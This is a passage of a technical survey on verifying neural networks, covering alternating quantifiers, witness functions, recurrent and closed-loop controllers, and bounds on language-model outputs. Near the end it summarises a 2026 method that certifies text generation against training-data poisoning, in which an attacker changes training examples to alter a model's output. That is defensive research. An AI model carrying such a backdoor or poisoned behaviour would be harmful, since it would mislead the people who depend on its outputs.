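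The two extreme values fail because they are outside the input range. Each of the others works only for a single value of y, which the two conditions already cover. For example, x = 1/2 requires y = 1. The whole "there exists" statement is therefore equivalent to 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.

The original property now reads "for all y, if 0 ≤ y ≤ 1, then 0 ≤ y ≤ 1", which is true. If we instead require every number from 0 to 1.1 to be an output, the algorithm searches for an exception with 0 ≤ y ≤ 1.1 and either y < 0 or y > 1. The terms are now 0, 1 and 1.1, and the average of the last two is 1.05. No input produces 1.05, so the property is false.

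With 100 terms there would be 5,052 tests. Each test adds another copy of the formula, and the next elimination starts from this longer formula. Ferrante and Rackoff show that one elimination raises the length of a formula to at most its 14th power. The bound is the 196th power for two eliminations and the 2,744th for three. These are worst-case limits, but they explain why nobody would apply the method directly to an image classifier.

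### What each alternation costs

The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how many alternations they need. Problems in NP, its first level, involve deciding whether there exists a certificate that passes a quick check. Problems in the second level involve deciding whether there exists a u such that, for all v, a quick check succeeds. Each further alternation adds a level. Most researchers believe that every level contains problems harder than any in the level below.

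*Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985), by Eduardo Sontag, proves that linear real arithmetic follows this hierarchy exactly. Deciding sentences that begin with "there exists" and have k − 1 alternations is complete for level k. No alternation gives NP, the class of ordinary queries, and one alternation gives the second level. Sentences that begin with "for all" belong to the complementary class at the same level, since refuting one means proving a sentence that begins with "there exists".

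*Computing over the reals with addition and order* (Cucker and Koiran, 1994) proves that, in a model of computation based on addition and comparison, quantifying over real numbers is equivalent to quantifying over strings of zeros and ones, and therefore no harder.

This difficulty also arises with ReLU networks. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, we can assign some inputs to "there exists" and the rest to "for all". Deciding whether some setting of the first group makes the formula false for every setting of the second is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. We can express this question on the network by requiring the tent maps for the first group to output 0 and the sum of all the other terms to stay above 0. Therefore, even a polynomial number of calls to a perfect verifier for ordinary queries would probably not be enough to solve all such problems.

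Deciding a sentence can take much more computation when the number of alternations is unlimited. Ferrante and Rackoff give an elimination procedure that takes time up to 2^(2^(cn)) for a sentence of length n, where c is a constant. Their second procedure restricts each quantifier to a finite set of fractions and needs only exponential memory. They cite Fischer and Rabin's proof that, for almost every length n, some sentences take at least exponential time. This lower bound holds even for a machine that can guess certificates, so it does not depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

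All this assumes linear arithmetic, which excludes some natural properties. Suppose the adjustable setting is the tent map's second weight, w. The property "there exists a w that is safe for every x" then contains w · ReLU(x − 1/2), a product of two unknowns. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) notes that sentences with multiplication can still be decided in PSPACE if the number of alternations is fixed. *$\exists \mathbb{R} \subseteq \textsf{CH}$* (2026) improves this by placing them in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes within PSPACE defined by repeatedly counting solutions. Its bound for one alternation is level 35, which the paper does not claim is the best possible.

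### Guessing and checking

Counterexample-guided synthesis uses an ordinary verifier to check properties of the form "there exists a p such that, for all x, ...". One program proposes a value for p, and the verifier searches for an x on which that value fails. Each new proposal has to work for every counterexample found so far. If the verifier finds no counterexample, the latest p proves the property. If no p works for all the collected counterexamples, the property is false.

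For example, the claim that a single shift a is safe in every state is false. The first proposal might be a = 0, for which the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0, where the output is 0. The only allowed shift that works at x = 0 is 1/4, so that is the next proposal. The verifier then returns x = 1, which needs a shift of −1/4 or less. No shift works for both states, so these two counterexamples refute the claim, even though there are infinitely many possible shifts.

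The number of proposals needed can depend heavily on which counterexamples the verifier returns. Suppose we want a number c such that f(x) ≤ c for every x from 0 to 1. We start with c = 0 and always propose the smallest c that fits the counterexamples so far. If the verifier first returns x = 1/2, where f reaches its maximum of 1, we next propose c = 1, and the verifier proves that this bound holds.

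But a verifier may return any counterexample. If it returns 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time, the proposed values of c are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. After 20 rounds, c is still about a millionth below 1, and the loop never ends.

There are several remedies:

- The verifier can look for the largest violation, which makes each check an optimisation problem and usually takes longer.
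- The proposer can add a margin. A proposal of c = 1.1 would pass at once, but this works only if the property leaves some room.
- The program can generalise each counterexample to its whole linear piece. At x = 1/4, the second neuron is inactive, so y = 2x for every x up to 1/2. This piece reaches 1, so c must be at least 1. A network has finitely many pieces, so the loop must end, though it may take exponentially many rounds.

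Generalisation is even more important when the property begins with "for all". To test whether every number from 0 to 1 is an output, the program proposes a number that might be missing, say y = 0.3. The verifier finds that x = 0.15 produces it. This rules out only y = 0.3 and leaves infinitely many other candidates. The formula x = y/2, taken from the same linear piece, rules out every candidate from 0 to 1.

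The proposer's problem can also become difficult. If p affects the network's computation, each counterexample adds another copy of the network to the proposer's query, so a hundred counterexamples for a network with 300 ReLUs would produce a query with 30,000 ReLUs.

Hadad and colleagues find certified circuits with a restricted version of this search, looking for a small circuit that agrees with the full network on all inputs in a region. Removing one component at a time avoids an open-ended search but does not guarantee the smallest circuit.

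### Supplying the missing choice

The rule x = y/2 is a witness function, a formula that computes a value for the "there exists" variable. Substituting the formula for that variable leaves a property with only "for all". For the shifted tent map, one witness is a = 1/4 − x/2, which moves every state x to x/2 + 1/4. The verifier has to prove only that f(x/2 + 1/4) is at least 1/2 for all x from 0 to 1. This output is x + 1/2 for the lower half of the states and 3/2 − x for the upper half, so the property holds.

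The witness can also be a second network, such as a trained controller that takes the state and returns an action. If the controller's output feeds into a network that predicts the result, the verifier can treat both as one larger network. A proof then covers the controller that will actually run, which is often more useful than knowing that some safe action exists.

A failed check rules out only the chosen witness, so the property may still be true. For example, the witness a = 0 fails at x = 0, although another action is safe in that state.

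Trained witnesses also rarely satisfy equations exactly. A network trained to compute x = y/2 will probably be slightly wrong almost everywhere, so f(x) will differ slightly from y. The verifier can then only prove a weaker property, for example that f(x) and y differ by at most 0.001.

Some true properties have no continuous witness. If the only shifts are 1/4 and −1/4, the witness has to jump from one to the other somewhere between x = 0 and x = 1. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot be the witness on its own. Rounding its output to one of the two shifts would solve this, but the verifier must then account for the rounding.

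Stability proofs for controllers are more demanding, because the witness is a whole function of the state, called a Lyapunov function. Training can supply this function, but the verifier still has to check it for every state. That check alone took about a day for each of Zhou and colleagues' quadrotor proofs.

### Preimages and boxes

A preimage is the set of all inputs whose outputs lie in a given set. For the tent map, the preimage of "at least 1/2" is the range from 1/4 to 3/4. If the input is a state and an action, the preimage of the safe outputs contains every safe pair. In the shift example, these are the pairs with 1/4 ≤ x + a ≤ 3/4 and −1/4 ≤ a ≤ 1/4. Projecting this set onto the x-axis, which means keeping x and dropping a, gives all the states that have a safe action. These are the states from 0 to 1, which proves the property.

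This is quantifier elimination done geometrically, and it can show which states have no safe action, not just whether any exist. But an exact preimage can have a separate part for each of the network's linear pieces, so it can be exponentially large. Projecting a part can also greatly increase the number of inequalities needed to describe it.

An approximation of the set of safe state-action pairs may be enough to prove or refute that every state has a safe action. To prove it, we need an inner approximation, which contains only safe pairs. Bound propagation can supply such a set, because every input where its lower bound on the output is at least 1/2 must be safe. If the set's projection onto the states covers all of them, every state has a safe action. An outer approximation contains every safe pair and possibly some unsafe ones, so it refutes the property if some state appears in none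 of its pairs.

Loose bounds can make an inner approximation useless. Over the range from 0 to 1, the chord gives the lower bound y ≥ 0 for the tent map, which identifies no safe inputs. Splitting the range at 1/2 makes the bounds exact, so they identify every safe input.

A simpler method divides the outer region into boxes and looks for one fixed choice per box. Two boxes are enough for the shift example, because a = 1/4 works for states from 0 to 1/2 and a = −1/4 works for states from 1/2 to 1. Checking a choice on a box is an ordinary query. If the proof for a box fails, the program can try another action or split the box. It can also check one state at a time. For example, if the controller can shift x by at most 1/5, the query for a safe action at x = 0 is unsatisfiable, which refutes the property.

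Box splitting requires a choice that still works when the state changes slightly. It cannot prove that a network outputs every y from 0 to 1, because each fixed x produces only one y, and even a narrow box contains many. If we allow an error of 0.01, each x covers a range of width 0.02, so 50 boxes are enough. But five outer variables with 50 divisions each would require 312.5 million boxes.

### What current tools accept

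The standard query formats for dedicated verifiers, VNN-LIB 1.0 and *VNN-LIB 2.0*, have no quantifiers, so they cannot express alternation. To verify an alternating property with such a tool, users must write a program around it that proposes values, supplies a witness or divides the region into boxes.

General SMT solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 accept linear real arithmetic with quantifiers in any order, so they can handle the tent-map examples directly. But the user has to write out the whole network as a formula, and these solvers lack the fast bound computations that make dedicated verifiers practical. In the Reluplex experiments, general SMT solvers failed on most of the ACAS Xu queries, even though those queries had no alternating quantifiers.

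The annual competition uses VNN-LIB files, so it has no benchmarks with alternating quantifiers. Its results therefore do not show how the methods above compare or how large a network each can handle.

### Query languages for networks

*Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) approaches the same problem from database theory. It proposes querying trained networks in much the same way as databases, where a query can return data as well as "yes" or "no".

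The first language is arithmetic over the real numbers with quantifiers and a symbol f for the network's function. Formulas can refer to f but not to individual neurons, so the network is a black box. If a formula leaves some variables without quantifiers, the answer is the set of all values of those variables that make it true, and quantifier elimination computes a description of that set.

In one example, a person who was refused credit wants to know the smallest change that would have led to approval. Given the original input a, the task is to find an x such that f(x) > 0.9 and, for all y with f(y) > 0.9, x is at least as close to a as y is.

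As written, this formula has no answer for the tent map and a = 0. The inputs with outputs above 0.9 are those strictly between 0.45 and 0.55, and none of them is closest to 0. Changing ">" to "≥" gives the answer 0.45.

The second language, FO(SUM), treats the network as a weighted graph of neurons. It can add up numbers over sets of neurons, much as SQL sums a column. Its quantifiers range over the finite set of neurons, not the real numbers, so it can express questions about the network's structure, such as which neurons could be removed without changing a given output much.

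Grohe and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of inputs and layers, FO(SUM) can express every linear query in the black-box language, including queries about all real inputs and queries with alternating quantifiers. The proof divides the input space into finitely many cells and identifies each cell by a short list of neurons. In the tent map, the two neurons change phase at 0 and 1/2, so quantifying over neurons is enough to find these points and the gaps between them. This approach resembles the use of test values in Ferrante and Rackoff's method.

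FO(SUM) can also express some properties of f that the black-box language cannot, such as whether the integral of f from 0 to 1 is zero. To prove this, Grohe and colleagues construct functions with equally large spikes, some pointing up and others down. The integral is zero exactly when there are as many upward spikes as downward ones, and the black-box language cannot express that comparison.

Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, notes that any fixed FO(SUM) query takes polynomial time in the size of the network. By the translation, a fixed alternating property of networks with, say, two inputs and three layers can therefore be decided in polynomial time. This is consistent with the hardness results above, in which the number of inputs, layers or variables can grow. The polynomial's exponent may be far too large for practical use, and Grohe and colleagues present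 the black-box language mainly as a standard for comparing expressive power.

With no limit on the number of layers, the only questions about f that FO(SUM) can express are trivial ones, which have the same answer for every network. It cannot even express f(0) = 0. Each formula can examine the graph only up to a limited distance, and one can stretch a network past that distance by inserting long chains of neurons that pass their values along unchanged.

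*Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) adds recursion, so that a query can compute each neuron's value from the values of earlier neurons, however many layers the network has. Unrestricted recursion can square a number repeatedly and reach 2^(2^n) after n steps, so the paper also defines a "scalar" version that limits multiplication. Scalar queries always run in polynomial time.

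The scalar version can evaluate any network on a given input, but unless P = NP, it cannot express whether f is nonzero for *some* input. Grohe and colleagues prove that this question is NP-hard even for networks with one input and one output. Their network uses the binary digits of its single input, a real number between 0 and 1, as the truth values of all the variables in a 3-SAT formula.

They conjecture that the unrestricted version cannot express every linear black-box query either, but this remains open. A stronger language that repeatedly rewrites the graph, adding new elements as needed, can express all of these queries. It needs a number of rounds proportional to the network's depth.

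## Networks applied a fixed number of times

In the queries so far, the solver chose the input for every run of a network directly. In many systems, one run helps to determine the input of the next. There are three common arrangements:

| Arrangement | What passes from one step to the next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A network fed its own output | The output | The tent map applied ten times |
| A recurrent network | A memory, which the network combines with a new input | A system that identifies a speaker from a recording |
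| A closed loop | The state of an environment that the network's output changes | A cruise-control network that sets a car's acceleration |

A recurrent network has memory units, which store a neuron's value for use in the next step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives an example with a single neuron. Its output is ReLU(input + memory), where the memory is the neuron's previous output and starts at 0. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

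The number of steps that a property covers is its horizon. This section deals with properties whose horizon is a fixed number.

### Stating a property over several steps

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) write such properties in linear temporal logic. Besides "and", "or" and "not", this logic has phrases about time, such as "always during the next k steps", "at some point within k steps" and "A holds until B does". When k is fixed, each phrase is shorthand for a longer formula. "Always" joins the conditions for each step with "and", while "at some point" joins them with "or".

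The tent map satisfies the property "from any start between 0.1 and 0.9, the value is at least 1/2 at some point within three steps". A counterexample would have to stay below 1/2 at the start and after each of the three steps. The map doubles any value below 1/2, so three steps would take a start of at least 0.1 to at least 0.8, which is a contradiction.

This property alternates quantifiers, because for every start there must exist a suitable step. With only four steps to check, "there exists" becomes an "or", as it did earlier for a finite set of actions. The same applies to the two standard properties of closed loops. An avoid property requires that the system never enter an unsafe state, and a reach property requires that every start lead to a goal region at some step.

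Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide every property with a fixed horizon if linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" can describe the network and its environment. The resulting formula needs one set of variables per step, so its length grows in proportion to the horizon.

### Unrolling

The most direct method is unrolling, which replaces t applications of a network with one deeper network made of t copies. Any verifier for ordinary networks can then process the result. When a recurrent network is unrolled, neurons in each copy serve as the memory units for the next copy. Jacoby and colleagues count (t − 1)·n new nodes for n memory units over t steps, so a network with 64 memory units that reads 100 inputs gains 6,336 nodes.

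The unrolled network grows in proportion to t, but its number of linear pieces can grow exponentially. Two copies of the tent map produce a graph with two peaks and four straight pieces, and t copies produce 2^t pieces with only 2t neurons. Ten copies therefore produce 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons, while a network with one input and a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 ReLUs to compute the same function. Telgarsky used the tent map to demonstrate this kind of gap.

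Half of the 2t neurons are always active, and the other t are unstable. Each of the 2^t combinations of the unstable neurons' phases occurs for some input. The iterated tent map is therefore an unusually bad case, since most of the possible combinations never occur in a typical trained network.

Unrolling can also find a cycle. Suppose we want a starting value that returns to itself after exactly three applications of the tent map. After its version line, the query in VNN-LIB 2.0 could read:

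```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(declare-network h
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input R real [1])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= V[0] Y[0]) (>= V[0] Y[0])))
(assert (and (<= R[0] W[0]) (>= R[0] W[0])))
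(assert (and (<= S[0] X[0]) (>= S[0] X[0])))
(assert (< X[0] Y[0]))
```

The second and third assertions feed each copy's output into the next copy, and the fourth requires the last output to equal the first input. The final assertion requires the value to rise on the first step, which excludes 0 and 2/3, the values the map leaves unchanged. It still allows every longer cycle, because the value must rise at some step of the cycle and we can start from that step.

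Suppose the solver tries the inactive phase in the first copy and the active phase in the other two. Starting from x, the three copies output 2x, 2 − 4x and 8x − 2 in turn. Setting 8x − 2 equal to x gives x = 2/7 and the cycle 2/7 → 4/7 → 6/7 → 2/7, so the query is satisfiable.

The cycle exists for the mathematical function on values of type `real`, but a program that uses ordinary 64-bit numbers cannot follow it for long. A computer cannot store 2/7 exactly in binary, and the map doubles any error at every step. Even if the program starts as close to 2/7 as possible, it leaves the cycle and reaches 0 within 55 steps.

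Jacoby and colleagues verify recurrent networks using an inductive invariant instead of unrolled copies of the network. On a small speaker-recognition network with a horizon of 180 steps, their method took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, an earlier tool based on unrolling, had not finished after 24 hours.

### How errors build up

Incomplete methods avoid the exponential number of cases, but their bounds can loosen with every step. Plain interval bounds on the tent map, for example, loosen quickly. As before, a and b are the outputs of the two hidden neurons, and the network's output is 2a − 4b.

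| Step | Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Computed output range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −2 to 2 |
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | −6 to 4 |
| 3 | −6 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3.5 | −14 to 8 |

The true range is 0 to 1 at every step, but after ten steps the computed range is −2,046 to 1,024. Each step repeats the mistake of treating a and b as independent, starting from a range that earlier steps have already widened.

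Linear bounds remove the problem in this case. With α = 1/2, they give the exact range 0 to 1 after one step, and the verifier can start the next step from that range. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes this procedure for discrete-time closed-loop systems. The verifier bounds the next state, uses the resulting box as the new set of starting states, and repeats.

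A box still loses information because it doesn't record which starting value led to which state. For example, the tent map's value after two steps, x₂, is at most four times its starting value, x₀. A verifier that stores only ranges can establish that both values lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't prove the bound. If it keeps the linear bounds x₁ ≤ 2x₀ and x₂ ≤ 2x₁, it can combine them into x₂ ≤ 4x₀.

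Some growth comes from the function itself, and no better method can remove it. Each step of the tent map can double the distance between two nearby values, so ten steps can multiply it by 1,024. A robustness property that holds at radius 0.1 for one application may therefore hold only up to a radius of about 0.0002 for ten.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) compute a bound on this sensitivity for recurrent networks by solving a single optimisation problem that covers all the steps. On a simulated system of connected tanks, their bounds stayed reasonably close to estimates from experiments as the sequences grew longer. They also found that errors in the network's initial memory have more effect than people often assume, which matters for controllers that restart frequently.

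### Bounds first, exact constraints second

Hosseini and colleagues first try a fast method, bound propagation through time, which computes bounds on the environment's state and the network's memory together, one step at a time. If this fails to prove the property, the verifier uses an exact method and builds a mixed-integer program. The verifier writes the constraints for step t in terms of the variables for step t − 1, and continues back to the start.

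They illustrate the difference with a recurrent network that receives two new inputs, p and q, between 0 and 1 at each step. Its output z starts at 0 and follows the rule

new z = ReLU(ReLU(q − p) − ReLU(p + q) + old z).

Interval bounds allow the first inner ReLU to be 1 while the second is 0, so the upper bound on the output z rises by 1 at every step. The bound reaches 3 after three steps, so the method can no longer prove that z is at most 2. Under the exact constraints, the first inner ReLU is never larger than the second, so z is always 0.

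The exact method can still use the failed bounds. They show that p + q is never negative, so the second inner ReLU is always active and needs no binary variable. Hosseini and colleagues call this use of the bounds adaptive splitting.

They tested the combination on a simulated lunar lander, which a recurrent network with two layers of 32 neurons steers in uncertain wind. The property limits the lander's tilt after t steps. This table gives the times for a limit of 6 degrees, with a timeout of 10,000 seconds:

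| Steps | RNSVerify (unrolling) | Recursive program alone | With bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | Under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 6 | Timeout | 93 s | 73 s |
| 10 | Timeout | 1,392 s | 396 s |

Bound propagation alone settled the one-step and three-step queries in the last column. The paper describes the speed-up over the recursive program at longer horizons as around an order of magnitude, but at ten steps it was between 3.5 and 4.1 times for the three tilt limits tested. The speed-up over unrolling was larger. However, ten steps are a small part of a landing, and verification time rose eightfold between five steps and ten.

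The exact constraints must be linear, but the lander's physics involves sines and cosines. Hosseini and colleagues therefore used a piecewise-linear approximation of the environment, so the results apply to the real equations only as far as the approximation matches them. In another experiment, two or four agents with smaller networks had to reach landmarks and stay there. Verification time grew almost exponentially as the horizon rose from zero to nine steps. The paper also treats some properties without a fixed horizon.

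### Splitting only the steps that matter

Another way to limit the errors is to split a few unstable neurons in the unrolled network. A 2019 method called POPQORN had already extended linear bound propagation to recurrent networks. Later tools improved the sets that a verifier carries from step to step. For example, in *NNV 2.0*, Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues build the star set for each new memory state directly from the previous one, without unrolling. They report that the approximate version of this method is 100 to 5,000 times faster than earlier methods.

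*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts from POPQORN's bounds. If these fail to prove a property, the verifier ranks the unstable neurons at all time steps by their estimated influence on the correct class's score. It then splits the top five one at a time, beginning with the earliest step. Early splits are especially valuable because an error at step 1 passes through every later step.

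In the worked example, one neuron at step 1 and another at step 2 are unstable. The correct class scores at least 0.18, but a rival class could score up to 0.21, so the bounds do not prove that the correct class scores higher. The verifier then splits the neuron at step 1 into two cases. In one case, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19. In the other, the correct class scores at least 0.27 and the rival at most 0.17. This proves the property without splitting the neuron at step 2.

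Lin and Hong tested networks that process CIFAR-10 images as sequences, and others that process handwritten digits as series of pen strokes. For each of 50 inputs, they increased the perturbation radius until POPQORN's bounds failed, then tried splitting at that radius. The table shows how many times splitting succeeded where the bounds had failed, for ReLU networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons.

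| Data | Steps | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The success rate fell from 64 per cent at eight steps to 13 per cent at 45, although the two figures come from different data. With a fixed number of splits, more of the total error remains as steps are added. The success rate can also overstate the improvement, because Lin and Hong raised the radius in steps of 0.001 and a repaired failure may extend the proven radius by only that much.

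The experiments also included long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which use sigmoid and tanh functions to control what the memory keeps. An LSTM with eight hidden neurons recovered 38 of 49 failures at two steps, but only 15 of 50 at seven. Each step adds four curved functions that the verifier has to enclose.

### Controllers and continuous physics

Closed loops introduce a second source of error because the verifier must also enclose the environment's behavior. A controller typically reads the state at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, and keeps its output constant until the next reading. Between readings, the state follows differential equations.

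Suppose the state x changes at the rate u, and every 0.1 seconds the controller sets u to −x. A network can compute −x as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). Each call multiplies the state by 0.9, so a state between −1 and 1 shrinks to within about 0.005 of zero after 50 calls.

If the verifier passes only ranges between the network and the physics, it records that x and u both lie between −1 and 1, but not that they have opposite signs. The computed range for the next state is then −1.1 to 1.1. This range grows by a tenth at each call, and after 50 calls it extends to about 117 in both directions. To avoid this growth, the verifier must carry the relationship between x and u from the network into the physics. Linear bounds that express u in terms of x do this, and with them the verifier can prove that the range shrinks by a tenth at each call.

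*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses Taylor models to bound the motion of a system controlled by a neural network. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For each control period, CROWN first bounds the network's output in terms of the current state. The verifier then treats that output as an extra, constant state variable and computes a Taylor model of the motion until the next reading. The result encloses the motion at every moment between readings, so the verifier does not miss a collision that happens then.

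CORA represents both the network and the physics with polynomial zonotopes. In these, the numbers between −1 and 1 that scale a zonotope's vectors can be multiplied together, so the sets can have curved boundaries. JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physics.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead unrolls the whole loop into a single graph. Its tool, CLIPPER, encloses the physics between linear bounds so it can pass bounds through both the physics and the networks. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable, at any time step. This is the branch-and-bound approach that works best for single runs, applied to closed loops.

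### The 2026 closed-loop competition

The annual ARCH-COMP event compares tools for closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a car ahead brakes suddenly, and the controller has to keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The controller runs every 0.1 seconds, or 50 times in total. The table shows the results of three tools on some of the benchmarks, with the times taken for proofs.

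| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Controller calls | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 100 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 192 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, standard training | 128 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 128 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
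| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 40 | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

Network size again explains little of the difference in difficulty. The unicycle's controller has more than twice as many neurons as the quadrotor's, but all three tools verified it within 11 seconds. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which start uncertain. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting region into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the region to a hundredth of its width in each of those six dimensions.

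Training greatly affected verification time on the navigation benchmark, where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The two controllers have the same structure, but the developers trained one on whole sets of states instead of individual states. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster than the other.

The cart-pole benchmark has the longest horizon. Its controller balances a pole on a moving cart, acting every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times in total. No tool proved the full property, but CORA succeeded in 227 seconds for a starting region with 40 per cent of the original width in each dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the computed sets too large. The docking benchmark also remains unsolved, and they blame its curved safety limit, which depends on the spacecraft's speed and distance.

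One benchmark is a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu. Every second, one of nine networks advises a pilot how fast to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten steps. This requirement is a much more direct test of safety than a property of a single advisory. The pilot may respond with any of several accelerations, but the tools that reported results fixed this choice in advance, so their results don't cover every sequence of choices a pilot could make. With the middle acceleration, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for two of the four initial climb rates and found violations for the other two. With the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together at each step, they proved safety for only one of the four.

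Counterexamples also need more care here than in earlier sections, because simulations of continuous physics are approximate and a simulated crash does not strictly prove that the system can crash. If a simulation violates the property, CORA repeats it with guaranteed bounds.

Details of the control loop can even change the result. Three of the tools proved the single-pendulum benchmark safe with a controller that reacts at fixed intervals. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and it found a violation. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

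None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Single-run verifiers can sometimes handle networks with over a hundred million parameters, so closed-loop verification is far behind in scale. The verdicts were almost the same as in 2025, when the organisers used the same benchmarks, although JuliaReach became faster on several of them, sometimes by a factor of three or more.

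### Text generation as repeated application

A language model also runs repeatedly. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), one token is chosen and added to the text, and the model runs again. The horizon is the number of tokens in the response.

No published method appears to unroll a language model in this way and prove a property of its responses for a region of inputs. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) write in *BEAVER* that existing network verifiers cannot handle the combination of random choice, repeated steps and rules for selecting tokens. Their tool, also called BEAVER, takes one fixed prompt instead of a region of inputs and computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the response has a given property.

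BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. At each step, it takes the most probable unfinished response, runs the model once, and adds every possible next token as a branch. When a response is complete, a separate program checks whether it has the property. Suppose the responses found to have the property have a total probability of 0.6, and those found to violate it have a total of 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is undecided, so the probability that a response has the property lies between 0.6 and 0.7. If the user requires at least 0.9, the prompt is already certain to fail.

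BEAVER uses branch and bound without relaxation. It runs the model unchanged instead of enclosing its neurons, so it can handle models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based method did, with fewer runs of the model.

Showing that a prompt is risky only requires finding enough violations. Proving it safe requires examining responses that account for most of the probability, which is hard when responses are long. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the most likely response would have a probability of less than 0.00003. BEAVER has a shortcut for violations that later tokens cannot undo. For instance, once a response contains a private address, every continuation is also a violation.

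Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) also explore a tree of responses in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, and express properties in a probabilistic temporal logic. They keep only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen number and total probability. Their results therefore describe the model restricted to those tokens, and do not bound the effect of the tokens left out.

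A different kind of guarantee covers changes to the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) has a group of models vote on each token before any of them continues. For each position, it computes how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter the vote. If the first three tokens require at least 5, 3 and 8 changes respectively, an attacker would have to change at least 3 examples to alter any of them.

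The minimum is enough because tokens are discrete. As long as the vote on the first token stays the same, the models receive the same text at the second step, so no error builds up between tokens. The same reasoning could help a conventional verifier. Suppose a model always picks its most likely token, and the property is that small changes to the numbers representing a prompt never alter the first 50 tokens of the response. This property splits into 50 local robustness queries, one for each token, with the earlier tokens fixed. Each query needs only one copy of the network, but the verifier would still have to handle a full-sized language model.

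## Networks applied without a limit on the number of steps

A controller that balances a pole should keep it upright no matter how many steps it runs. For the tent map, the simplest property of this kind is that a value starting anywhere between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1.

Unrolling cannot express a property that must hold for any number of steps, because it uses one copy of the network per step and a formula can contain only a fixed number of copies. Adding "for all t", where t is the number of steps, doesn't help, because quantifiers in linear real arithmetic range over the values of variables, whereas t would determine the length of the formula.

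No linear formula without copies can solve the problem in general. For example, the set of starting points from which the tent map eventually reaches 0 consists of exactly the fractions from 0 to 1 whose denominator is a power of two. From 3/8, the map goes to 3/4, 1/2, 1 and then 0. Between any two of these fractions there are both more of them and numbers outside the set. Quantifier elimination turns any linear formula about a single number x into comparisons of x with finitely many constants. Such a formula can describe only a finite collection of points and intervals, so it cannot describe this set.

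### A network that can run any program

No algorithm can answer every verification question about a ReLU network applied without a limit on the number of steps, because repeatedly applying such a network can simulate any computer program. Programs are usually modeled as Turing machines, in which a control unit with finitely many states reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever halts.

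Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, built a recurrent network that simulates a Turing machine. Its activation function σ limits values to between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs can compute it, since σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). The network stores the tape as two stacks of symbols, one for each side of the reading head. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.

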